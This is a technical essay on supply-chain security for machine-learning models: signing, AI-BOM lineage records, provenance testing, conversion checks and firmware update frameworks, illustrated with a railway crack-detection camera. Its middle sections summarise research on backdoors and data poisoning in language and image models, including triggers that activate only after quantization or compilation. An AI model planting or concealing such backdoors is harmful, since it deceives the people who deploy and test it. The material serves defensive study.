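By late 2026, some large publishers were signing their models routinely. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has signed every model in its NGC catalog just before publishing it. The worked example is a model for dashboard cameras that NVIDIA had pruned, or made smaller by removing some of its weights. As with the camera's compressed model, the signature does not link the pruned file to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that compressed language models often come from a third party, which can sign a doctored copy as easily as a faithful one.

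According to IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models*, IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, although its verification page calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, that signs models automatically when someone uploads them. This takes almost no effort from the publisher, but the signature shows only which account uploaded the model.

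Checking has made less progress. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reported in July that operators still had to arrange their own verification of downloaded models, although Red Hat ships a component that verifies them for server clusters. The standard tool is a Python package whose October 2025 release was still labelled "Alpha". The railway would probably run it on the depot's server and rely on the camera's own update check for the last step.

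### Why models have a supply-chain problem

*Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, makes the usual case for signing. Training a large model costs far more than adapting an existing one, so developers download models from public hubs and build on them. They have to trust the publisher's description. Attackers have exploited this by uploading malware inside model files and imitating the names of well-known organizations. Researchers also found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers publish under other people's names.

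Meiklejohn and colleagues doubt that technical measures can prevent all such attacks, so they propose making the attacks detectable. Publishers would sign their models and record each signature in Sigstore's public log. A publisher who watches the log could then spot a forged release, and a customer could check that everyone else received the same version. Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing feature, which required publishers to manage their own keys.

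The paper considers the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are still changing too quickly, and that any worthwhile solution would cost too much. It answers that hubs can add signing cheaply without changing the software that trains models. That seems right for the delivery of models. The railway gets its detector from a contractor instead of a public hub, but the contractor may well have started from a hub model, so the same risk exists one step earlier.

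The analogy with ordinary software is weaker for training. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare training data to a program's dependencies, and training to the build. Rebuilding a program can sometimes expose tampering, but a second training run costs about as much as the first and usually gives different weights even when nobody has tampered with either run. Engineers also can't read a detector's weights as they would source code and see that it will miss a certain kind of crack. Customers therefore depend on records for this part of the supply chain.

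### Recording a model's history

A lineage record lists the model from which the developer started, the data used for training and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), and the results of evaluations. An AI-BOM puts this in a machine-readable form. In CycloneDX, a shortened entry for the camera's detector might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "railcam-detector",
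  "version": "3.1",
  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "open-detector-base",
      "version": "2.0"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "object-detection",
      "datasets": [{"ref": "rail-images-2026"}]
    },
    "quantitativeAnalysis": {
      "performanceMetrics": [{
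        "type": "recall",
        "value": "0.957",
        "slice": "cracks over 20 mm"
      }]
    }
  }
}
```

If somebody later finds a flaw in `open-detector-base`, the railway can tell that its cameras may have inherited it. The dataset entry would let an engineer ask which image sensors took the training pictures. The recall figure means the detector found 95.7% of the longer cracks in the supplier's test, which the railway can compare with its requirement of 95%. SPDX has similar fields for models and datasets.

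Software can act on these entries. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) set up a server cluster that read a model's AI-BOM before running it. The cluster refused to run a correctly signed model because of its license. The model, its signature and its AI-BOM crossed into a disconnected network as one signed file, which would also suit a railway depot without an internet connection.

Few models come with such a record. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* notes that existing documentation is often buried in PDFs and long blog posts. IBM released machine-readable metadata for Granite 4.0 as a first step towards a full AI-BOM.

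An AI-BOM is only as reliable as whoever wrote it, so CoSAI treats every statement in it as a claim by a named party. It distinguishes claims about a file's hash, about the process and inputs that produced the file, and about the file's properties, such as a test score. CoSAI also defines three levels of maturity. At level 1, the supplier signs the finished detector. At level 2, signatures also link the detector to its base model and other dependencies. Level 3 adds structured, signed statements about training and test results, which the depot's server could use to reject any detector with a stated recall below 95%.

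CoSAI overstates the benefit of signing when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when a model fails. If a signed detector misses a crack and a train derails, the signature makes it easier to show who produced the detector.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more ambitious scheme, which would link every stage from the training data to individual outputs in a chain of signed records, each containing the hash of the one before it. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one does not have the status of a standard. The March version expired in October, but Liu and Tsai cite an August revision.

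Sharif uses a Merkle tree for training data. The supplier hashes every training image, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Publishing this hash commits the supplier to the whole set without revealing the images. The supplier can later prove that an image was in a set of one million by disclosing only about 20 other hashes, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20.

This would help if the railway learned that a batch of training images had wrong labels. But the tree proves only that an image was in the set the supplier hashed, not that the supplier trained the model on that set and nothing else. Cryptographic proofs of the training itself exist, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none shown to work at the scale of large models. Sharif's sample record also has a field for the number of documents flagged as possible poisoning. A supplier that had screened its data badly could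 sign a record with a zero in that field in good faith.

### Testing lineage from the model itself

When records are missing or the railway doubts them, it can look for signs of ancestry in the model. One approach, described in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), compares outputs and relies on the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly. The tester gives the same varied prompts to the suspect model g, its supposed parent f, and control models that are not parents of g. Let m(f, g) be the share of prompts on which f and g give the same output. The tester concludes that g comes from f if m(f, g) is significantly higher than m(c, g) for every control c.

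In a hypothetical example, f matches g on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the best control matches g on 540. If we treat the two counts as independent, the standard error of the difference in match rates is about 0.022. The observed difference of 0.08 is about 3.6 standard errors. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, even after correcting for testing several controls.

In tests on more than 600 language models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the pairs the method reported as related were related (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real descendants (its recall). These figures may not hold for a crack detector. Two good detectors should agree on most images because both are right, so the railway would learn more about whether they are related from images on which they make the same mistake.

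Another approach compares the weights. If two networks were trained independently, the correlation between corresponding layers of n weights should have a magnitude of around 1/√n, or 0.001 for a million weights. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent, with a correlation near 1. Someone who wants to hide the relationship can reorder a network's internal units without changing its output, so anyone comparing the weights has to undo such changes first.

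Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, tested a fingerprint of this kind on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of language models and classified all of them correctly. Even with no false alarms in 90 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. That would be acceptable for checking one claimed parent, but if the railway searched 50 candidates, it should expect one or two false matches.

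Cisco released a free tool for this purpose, the Model Provenance Kit, in April 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Cisco Introduces Model Provenance Kit to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Security*, explains that the tool compares models by their weights and comes with a written definition of descent, which includes fine-tuning, compression and merging but not a shared design or shared training data. Underhill reports that the tool can identify derived models with "a high degree of confidence" but gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how far to trust a match.

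Cisco's definition also includes distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate an older one's outputs. The new model may have a different structure and start from random weights, so it is unclear how comparing the two models' weights would reveal the connection.

The railway could check part of the AI-BOM by comparing model weights. If the supplier names a public base model, an engineer could test whether the camera's weights resemble that model's. A match would support the base model entry but leave the training data unverified.

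### Hidden behavior from training

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The camera's detector might find 96 of every 100 cracks in acceptance tests, but none when a certain paint mark is visible on the rail. If the backdoor enters during training, the supplier may sign the finished model without knowing the backdoor is there.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings no practical test can find such a behavior. They imagine a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. The company delivers a backdoored model h* in place of the honest model h and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a slight change to any input that leads h* to give the output it wants. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

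|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h*) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

Here n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. The test does almost no better than a coin toss at telling the two models apart.

The result's scope depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only run the model, the theorem covers any classifier. Provided secure digital signatures exist, finding even one input on which h and h* differ is infeasible. If the tester can also read the weights and training data, the proof covers a much narrower class, mainly models that learn only a final layer on top of randomly chosen features. It also assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. The camera's detector has many trained layers, so the result for testers who can read the weights doesn't directly apply to it, and someone who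 inspected those weights might find a backdoor that testing would miss.

The stronger result still poses a problem for lineage records. In that proof, the dishonest company uses the agreed training data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. An AI-BOM that listed the data and method correctly would not reveal the tampering. The record would also have to show that the random numbers came from a source the company could not influence.

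A customer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for some problems, including those where the correct answer is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that finding cracks in photographs is such a problem. The 2022 theorem also shows only what a dishonest trainer could do, and is not evidence that any supplier has done it.

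Outsiders can also plant a backdoor by getting material into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make each one produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data. These results contradict the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger training sets safer.

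Sharif cites this result as holding for "all model and dataset sizes", which is more than the experiment showed. The largest model was small by current standards, and gibberish is a simple behavior to implant. An attacker also has to get the documents past any filtering the developer does, and later training can weaken a backdoor. The models processed text, so the number 250 is a poor guide to how many images an attacker would need for the camera. But the result still undermines the argument that a few bad images must be harmless in a set of millions.

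Lineage records can still help against backdoors. If researchers discover a poisoned dataset, the records show which models were trained on it. The railway could also run a second detector on a sample of the same images and investigate when the two disagree. This works best if the detectors do not share a base model or training data, since otherwise both might have inherited the same backdoor. The railway could check the lineage records to see whether they do.

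## Converted and compressed copies of a model

A signature or lineage record applies to the model file its developer released, but a small device usually runs a compressed copy, as Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*. The copy has different bytes and may behave differently, so the railway has to decide what counts as the same model.

### From trained weights to the camera's chip

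The supplier's work on the crack detector might produce these files:

```
detector-fp32.onnx      40 MB   10 million trained weights, 32 bits each
detector-pruned.onnx    28 MB   7 million weights left after pruning
weights.onnx             7 MB   the same weights in 8 bits
detector-chip-a.bin      8 MB   compiled for the camera's accelerator
```

After pruning, quantization stores each remaining weight as a small integer. The converter replaces a weight w with

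q = round(w/s) + z.

Here s is the scale, which is the gap between neighboring values that the integers can represent, and z is the integer that stands for zero. The chip recovers an approximate weight as s(q − z). Suppose s = 0.01 and z = 3:

- For w = 0.437, w/s is 43.7, which rounds to 44, so q = 47. The chip recovers 0.44, an error of less than 1%.
- For w = −0.0034, w/s is −0.34, which rounds to 0, so q = 3. The chip recovers 0, and the weight has vanished.

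Suppose the network multiplies these two weights by two inputs and adds the results. With inputs of 1 and 1, quantization changes the sum from 0.4336 to 0.44. With inputs of 1 and 50, it changes the sum from 0.267 to 0.44. In an ordinary model, many such errors cancel out, and the 8-bit detector may find almost as many cracks as the original. The file's hash doesn't show whether the detector still works as well, because quantization changes the hash completely either way.

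A compiler then turns the 8-bit model into instructions for a particular accelerator, merging steps to save time. In a small example from *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the original model computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 and the compiled version computes 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but a chip rounds after each step, so their results can differ in the last digits.

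The supplier's signature on the 8-bit weights doesn't cover the compiled file that the camera runs. If the supplier had signed only the trained weights, no file on the camera would match the signature. Some runtimes compile the model on the device when they first load it, so the final file may not exist when the supplier signs the release.

### Three tests of sameness

The strictest test requires two files to have identical bits, which a hash check can verify. This test can't match a compiled file to the trained model, since the two never have the same hash. It can also reject a file that contains the right numbers. Liu and Tsai found that two kinds of processor stored different codes for blocks of all-zero weights, although both codes meant zero.

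A second test is to repeat the conversion. Someone other than the supplier takes the signed original, runs the same converter with the same settings, and checks that the result is identical to the released file. Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E).

Q is the converted file and W is the original weights. The recipe θ gives the precision of each group of weights, and C is the calibration data, which the converter uses to estimate which rounding errors matter most. M covers the other contents, such as metadata, and E is the environment, including the converter's version, the compiler that built it and the processor.

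This test can catch a dishonest converter, but a signature on the converted file cannot. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a converter that plants a backdoor by choosing whether to round each selected weight up or down. For example, the converter might store the weight 0.437 as 46 instead of 47, so the chip reads it as 0.43. Each change looks like ordinary rounding, but changing even one integer gives the file a different hash from an honest conversion.

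Few publishers record enough for anyone to run this test. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of language models in GGUF, a file format for compressed models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the environment used. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them.

The details missing from the published description were often small. Using that description alone, Liu and Tsai reproduced only one of eight files from four repositories. After they added the exact precision of each group of weights and a compiler setting, they reproduced seven on one type of processor and five on another. The compiler setting matters because some processors can multiply and add in a single step, rounding once instead of twice. This can change which scale the converter chooses, and therefore the stored integers.

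Repeating the conversion can't reveal a problem in its inputs. If the trained weights are bad, or someone chose the calibration data to cause harm, a conversion done without tampering reproduces the bad result exactly.

The third test compares behavior. Chen and colleagues define three grades of it for an original model M and its compiled version C:

1. *Semantic equivalence*: M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x, so all the scores are equal.
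2. *Decision equivalence*: M and C choose the same answer for every possible input.
3. *Observable decision equivalence*: M and C choose the same answer for every input in a finite test set.

They ran three image models through three widely used compilers, on both an ordinary processor and a graphics chip. The scores always differed, by less than one part in a million, so no compiler achieved the first grade. The answers matched on all 100 random test images for each model. The railway would like the second grade, but nobody can test every possible photograph of a rail, so in practice it gets the third.

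A behavior test should compare answers image by image, since two models with the same overall score can still disagree. If the 32-bit and 8-bit detectors each find 957 of 1,000 cracks, they could disagree about as many as 86, because each might miss a different 43. Even a full comparison leaves out unusual inputs, including any that an attacker has prepared.

### Models that change when someone converts them

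An attacker can also exploit quantization. In the example above, every weight between 0.435 and 0.445 becomes 47, so many different 32-bit models turn into the same 8-bit model. Those 32-bit models may behave differently, and an attacker can look for one that behaves well even though the shared 8-bit model does not. The railway might test the 32-bit version, find nothing wrong, and install the harmful 8-bit detector.

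*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described this threat for models that users download and quantize themselves. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the attack on image classifiers. At 32 bits, the tampered model was about 83% accurate on ordinary images, the same as a comparison model with a conventional backdoor. After quantization to 8 bits, the attacker's trigger worked more than 90% of the time. This is the quantization experiment closest to the camera's detector, although a classifier only names what is in a picture, while the detector also has to locate a crack.

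Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, using five models, a sixth with safety training, and three simple quantization methods. In one case, a tampered model's code was free of the tested security flaws 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% of the time after 8-bit quantization. The untampered model scored 70.5%, so a buyer comparing the two at full precision would have preferred the tampered one. Another tampered model mentioned McDonald's in almost none of its answers before quantization and in up to 74.7% afterwards.

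The methods in that study use a simple rule to set the scale. GGUF's most popular methods instead search for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error, which makes it harder to predict how a given weight will round. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that this complexity is not enough protection. They attacked three language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a single tampered model could target nine GGUF formats at once. In the worst case, the share of secure code fell from 100% to 11.3%, a gap of 88.7 percentage points. Sharif cites 88.7% as the attack's general success rate, but it is the largest gap in one scenario. For a different goal, making the model refuse harmless requests, the largest gap was 30.1 points. The attack may also be less reliable than these results suggest. In a preliminary test, Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a much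 smaller model and did not get a working backdoor.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested translation models of about 1 billion parameters on invented military messages. At 16 bits, the tampered models never swapped the words for friend and enemy. After quantization, they swapped 56% to 85% of them, depending on the model and method. An attack prepared for one format did not always work in another. One model swapped 84% of the words in the 8-bit format it was prepared for, 46% in one 4-bit format, and only 5% in two others. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The attack also reduced translation quality by five or six points on a standard scale, which a strict acceptance test might detect.

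Dardini and colleagues report that testing the exact quantized file would have exposed the behavior in all their experiments. Whether such testing works depends on the type of attack. Their translation models misbehaved on ordinary messages once quantized. The image classifiers needed both quantization and a trigger in the picture, so tests of the converted model on ordinary images would probably have missed the backdoor.

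### Backdoors that appear during compilation

The compiler attack by Chen and colleagues also needs a trigger. The tampered model amplifies the tiny rounding differences between itself and its compiled version until they change the answer. The researchers tested the attack on six image models, using three unmodified compilers and two kinds of chip. The trigger worked no more often than chance before compilation, but afterwards it worked at least 96% of the time in every setting and 100% of the time in almost all of them. On images without the trigger, the two versions gave the same answer at least 99.9% of the time. The attack also worked with two other compilers, including TensorRT, which NVIDIA makes for its own chips.

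Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the models before compilation, but this is a weak test of the detectors because the trigger had no effect at that stage. A small amount of retraining before compilation reduced the trigger's success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, depending on the model, which is still well above chance.

An attacker can also target one combination of compiler and chip. In one experiment, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip, but only at chance level in the five other combinations tested. If the railway owns several generations of camera, a clean result on the newest chip is weak evidence that the model is clean on the oldest.

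Chen and colleagues also looked for accidental effects in 100 popular image models with no known tampering. For 31 of them, they constructed image patterns that reliably made the compiled model give a different answer from the original. They call these patterns natural triggers, but the comparison with a backdoor is weak. They deliberately searched for images on which the model was almost exactly undecided between two answers, so even a minute rounding difference could change the result. The camera has the same problem at its alert threshold, where one version might score a possible crack at 0.4999999 and another at 0.5000001. Such cases should be rare in ordinary use, and the railway could have a person review scores close to the threshold.

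### Defenses that alter the weights

One defense against the quantization attacks is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing them, so that some of them round to different values. Egashira and colleagues tried this on a model whose 8-bit version wrote secure code only 18.5% of the time. The right amount of noise raised this to 97.5% with little effect on the model's other abilities. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6%, while ten times as much ruined the model's ability to write code. In the later GGUF experiments, the best amount differed between models by a factor of ten. A railway that doesn't know whether its detector has a backdoor, or what the backdoor does, would have trouble choosing the right amount of noise.

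In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) compared newer defenses on four language models. Several worked well against the older attacks, but most failed against a recent one that plants a few unusually large weights. Their own method remained effective. It compares the quantized model's internal calculations with those of the full-precision model on harmless inputs, and stores a small correction for the largest differences. Its compact version needs about 3.2% more memory. The method assumes that the full-precision model behaves well, and the camera's accelerator would have to support the extra calculation.

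These defenses make the conversion harder to verify. A repaired model no longer matches the standard conversion of the signed original, so anyone checking it has to repeat the repair as well. If the repair adds random noise, they also need the random seed. The supplier should therefore document the repair as another conversion step, including any seed used.

### Signing, repeating and testing each conversion

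The supplier can sign every derived model together with a statement of how it was made. Sharif proposes a record that contains the hashes of the original and converted files, the original's signature, the quantization method, and the name and hash of the converter. Liu and Tsai point out that this is not enough to repeat the conversion, because a hash identifies the converter without explaining how to build an equivalent one on another machine. The record also omits the calibration data. A fuller statement for the camera might look like this:

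```json
{
  "output": {"name": "detector-chip-a.bin", "sha256": "77d0e3a1..."},
  "source": {"name": "detector-fp32.onnx", "sha256": "b81f6c20..."},
  "recipe": {"pruning": "30%", "weights": "int8", "last_layer": "float32"},
  "calibration": {"name": "rail-sample.tar", "sha256": "0c94ad5e..."},
  "converter": {"version": "2.4.1", "sha256": "e52b9f07..."},
  "environment": {"processor": "x86-64", "compiler": "gcc 14.2",
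                  "merge_multiply_add": false},
  "target": "accelerator A"
}
```

The calibration entry should point to the exact data given to the converter. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one model's calibration statistics from the same text and original model. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly, and using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

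Sharif also suggests recording the rounding error in each layer and rejecting files in which it is unusually high. This would catch crude tampering but could miss subtler changes. Liu and Tsai changed the weights for a single word so that a model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and they kept every change small enough to pass as normal variation between untampered conversions. The railway should therefore require an exact match wherever one is possible.

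With one compiler setting, the GGUF methods that Liu and Tsai tested produced identical output on both platforms, except for the blocks of zeros in an older release. The setting had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they checked. The developers of the main GGUF converter had not made it the default by September 2026. Other converters, especially those that run on graphics chips, may not have such an easy fix.

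Independent firms could repeat conversions and publish the results in a public log, so that customers don't each have to do the work. Checking a random sample of the file would take less computation but give much weaker assurance. If a model has N blocks and someone has altered m of them, checking k random blocks detects the tampering with a probability of about 1 − e^(−km/N). For a language model with 27 million blocks, of which 100 are altered, someone would have to check about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of detecting the tampering. The camera's detector is small enough that the railway could repeat the whole conversion.

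The work grows with the number of different chips in the fleet. Suppose that by year 12 the railway has three generations of camera and updates the detector twice a year. Each update needs three compiled files, so there are six a year to sign, reproduce and test instead of two. Signing takes little extra effort once the supplier has automated it.

Repeating old conversions is harder. One file that Liu and Tsai failed to reproduce, after trying six configurations, came from an older converter that adapted itself to the machine it was built on. The supplier would need to archive the whole conversion environment for each chip at release, ideally as a disk image that still runs years later.

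To test the files, the railway needs at least one working camera of each generation on a bench. Running 10,000 stored images through a camera at 20 images per second takes just over eight minutes, so most of the cost comes from maintaining the bench and having someone investigate differences in the results. The railway can use the same images for all three generations. If two chips detect a crack in a picture and the third doesn't, an engineer can start by checking the third.

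The oldest chip may eventually limit the whole fleet, because its compiler might not support the operations that a new detector uses. The railway could then keep the cameras with that chip on an older detector, with its known weaknesses, or ask the supplier for a design that runs on all three chips but may find fewer cracks than the new detector would on the newer chips.

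## How a device checks an update

With three generations of camera in service, the supplier's download server holds detectors compiled for three chips, along with several years of old releases. The supplier signed all of these files, so an attacker who can't forge a signature can still do harm by choosing which genuine file a camera receives.

### What a valid signature leaves open

At least five kinds of attack or mistake get past a signature check:

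- *Rollback*: the device installs an older, validly signed version whose flaws are known.
- *Freeze*: an attacker withholds new releases by repeatedly sending the device old, validly signed information about which version is current.
- *Mix-and-match*: the device installs genuine files that don't work together, such as new firmware with a detector built for the old firmware.
- *Wrong delivery*: the device installs a genuine file meant for another device, such as a detector compiled for a different chip.
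- *Key theft*: an attacker signs a malicious file with the supplier's stolen key.

Even large companies have their signing keys stolen. In *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification*, Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues (2026) report that code-signing keys from Nvidia, Samsung and MSI have leaked in recent years.

An attacker who controls the network can also block updates. No update protocol can prevent this, but a good one lets the device or its operator notice.

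### Four signing roles

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification for securing software updates. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides the supplier's signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Main attack it limits |
|---|---|---|
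| Root | The list of public keys for all four roles | Key theft, because the supplier can replace a stolen key |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file on offer | Installation of files the supplier never released |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Mix-and-match |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the current snapshot, with a short expiry date | Freeze |

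The camera first updates its root file, then reads the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in that order. It downloads the firmware last and checks it against the hash in the targets list. To limit rollback, it rejects any of these signed lists with a lower version number than the copy it already has.

The timestamp expires quickly, so a server has to re-sign it automatically. The signing key therefore has to stay on a connected machine, where a thief is most likely to reach it. A thief with only that key could prolong a freeze but could not make the camera install a new file. The supplier can keep the other keys offline.

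A role can also require signatures from several keys. Suppose the root role has five keys and needs signatures from three of them. If each key had an independent 5% chance of theft, the chance that a thief got at least three would be about 0.12%. Thefts of keys kept in the same safe would not be independent, so the supplier should keep them in different places. If a thief gets enough root keys, TUF advises the supplier to assume that the thief has already taken over the devices.

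TUF does not interpret the contents of the files it delivers. The snapshot lets the camera confirm that its lists existed together on the server, but those lists may offer several firmware versions and several detectors, so something other than TUF has to choose a firmware version and a detector that work together.

### Separate servers for files and instructions

Uptane extends this design to road vehicles, where choosing the right files is harder because a car can contain more than 100 electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that run its brakes, locks and other functions. Uptane therefore uses two repositories. The Image repository holds all the released files and their signed descriptions, and people update it fairly rarely. The Director repository is an automated service that looks up each vehicle in an inventory database and signs instructions for that vehicle alone, listing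 each ECU's serial number and the file it should install. The Director must account for known conflicts between files, which limits both wrong delivery and mix-and-match.

One ECU, the Primary, downloads updates for itself and for the others, called Secondaries. The Primary must perform full verification, which means checking the signed lists from both repositories and confirming that they agree on each file's length and hash. Uptane recommends that both lists also include a hardware identifier and a release counter, which goes up with each new version. Someone who stole the Director's keys could then choose only genuine files that are for the right hardware and no older than the installed version.

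A Secondary with little memory may perform partial verification, which checks only the Director's targets list and the time, so an attacker who has stolen the Director's signing key and can send messages on the car's internal network might get it to install anything. Uptane's threat model assumes that an attacker may take over either repository, but not both. It also excludes physical tampering and malware that enters during the build.

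Tacchella and colleagues consider Uptane too specific to cars to generalize easily, although the Uptane standard suggests uses in medical devices and other connected equipment. Uptane's division of authority is probably the most useful part for the railway. The supplier could run the Image repository while the railway ran the Director and decided which approved release each of its 2,000 cameras should install. The railway would then have to run a secure signing service for 20 years.

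### The SUIT manifest

The IETF's SUIT working group (Software Updates for Internet of Things) has designed a manifest for small devices. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a signed bundle of information about the files, where to find them, and which devices should install them. It also contains installation commands, such as copying a file, comparing a hash or running a program. Because the supplier signs the manifest, the server that stores it doesn't have to be trustworthy, and an intruder on that server could at worst block updates.

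The manifest is not yet a published standard. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, has approved it as a Proposed Standard, but in early September 2026 the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page showed the 37th draft waiting in the publication queue for another document it refers to. The suit working group had published only two RFCs (the IETF's finished documents), both informational. One describes the architecture, and the other, *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates*, lists what a manifest must contain. A supplier building a camera now should record which draft it followed, since an engineer may need to know in year 15.

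A SUIT manifest can deliver files other than firmware. A companion draft, IETF's *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (2025), lists machine learning models among them.

### Updating firmware and model together

Suppose the camera's new detector, version 3.2, expects 12-bit images. Firmware 4.3.0 supplies them, while the old firmware supplies 8-bit images. If a camera installed only one of the two files, the detector would misread every picture. Moran and colleagues use the term "component set" for components that a device must update at the same time.

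The camera has two storage slots, each with room for a firmware image and a detector. It is running firmware 4.2.0 and detector 3.1 from slot A, and slot B is free. At 24 MB for the firmware and 8 MB for the detector, two slots take 64 MB. In readable form, with names in place of the numeric identifiers, the manifest might contain:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 1,
  "sequence_number": 57,
  "vendor_id": "railcam-supplier",
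  "class_id": "railcam-chip-a",
  "component_set": ["firmware", "detector"],
  "firmware": {"version": "4.3.0", "size_mb": 24, "sha256": "4be17a90..."},
  "detector": {"version": "3.2", "size_mb": 8, "sha256": "d2096cf3..."},
  "destination": "inactive slot"
}
```

The signature is outside the manifest, in an envelope that contains both. The camera then works through these steps:

1. It checks the signature before reading anything else, so that a stranger can't attack the program that reads manifests.
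2. It checks that it supports this manifest version and that the sequence number is not lower than its current one, which is 56.
3. It compares the vendor and class identifiers with its own. A camera with chip B stops here.
4. It checks that the manifest gives a file and a hash for both members of the set, and that the signer has permission to change both.
5. It downloads both files into slot B and compares their hashes with the manifest.
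6. It selects slot B and restarts.
7. The boot code checks the manifest's signature and class identifier again, then the hashes of both files, and starts the new firmware.

The last step extends secure boot to cover the model weights. Moran and colleagues recommend step 4's check on the set of components but do not require it, so the railway should ask for it in the contract. Every check after step 1 relies on values in the manifest that anyone with the supplier's signing key can set freely.

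The supplier decides how precise a class identifier is. When the substitute image sensor arrives in year 9, the supplier could give cameras with that sensor a new identifier. If it keeps the old one, both kinds of camera will accept the same detector. Calibration files need a narrower condition. A SUIT manifest can name a single device, so camera 413 would reject the file for camera 412.

An optional extension gives the railway some control over the timing of updates. *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) defines commands that make a device wait for a certain hour or for permission from its own application. A camera could then restart at night, after the last train.

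### When the power fails

Moran and colleagues require a device to be able to resume or repeat an interrupted update. This is mostly simple with two slots. If the power fails while the camera is writing to slot B, slot A is untouched, so the camera starts from slot A and tries again.

Switching slots is the risky step, so the camera should store its choice of slot in one small record that covers both files and that it can write in a single operation. If the firmware and the detector had separate records, a power cut between the two writes could leave firmware 4.3.0 running with detector 3.1.

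The new firmware may also crash after it starts. A watchdog, a timer that restarts a device when its software stops responding, can then return the camera to slot A. This works only if the camera has not yet raised its stored sequence number to 57, because it would then reject slot A's manifest, which is numbered 56. The camera should raise the number only after the new pair has passed a self-test, such as finding a crack in a stored picture. Moran and colleagues allow a device to fall back to an older manifest when the newest one fails, but note that some high-security systems may have to stop instead.

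Two slots do not help if both become corrupted. Regenscheid's 2018 guidelines for NIST (SP 800-193) cover this case by defining separate roots of trust for updating firmware, detecting corruption and recovering from it. The camera could recover by running a small program in read-only memory that fetches a signed image from the depot. The guidelines also cover the recovery of critical data, so the depot should keep a copy of every camera's calibration file, which a new firmware image can't replace.

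Under Uptane, an ECU without room for a second image overwrites the one it is running, preferably after sending a backup to the Primary. If the power fails during the overwrite, the ECU needs that backup to recover.

### Two years offline without a clock

In year 12, a technician takes out a camera that has been in the storeroom for two years and has no battery to keep its clock running. The depot distributes SUIT manifests through a TUF repository, and the supplier replaced its root keys three times while the camera was in storage.

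The old keys are the easier problem because the camera can update them in sequence. Under TUF, the supplier signs each new root file with the required number of old keys and the required number of new ones. The camera has root file 4, so it downloads files 5, 6 and 7 in order, checking each with the keys in the file before it. Only the last file has to be unexpired. This works as long as the server keeps every old root file and the camera still supports their signature types. A later section covers keys that expire for good.

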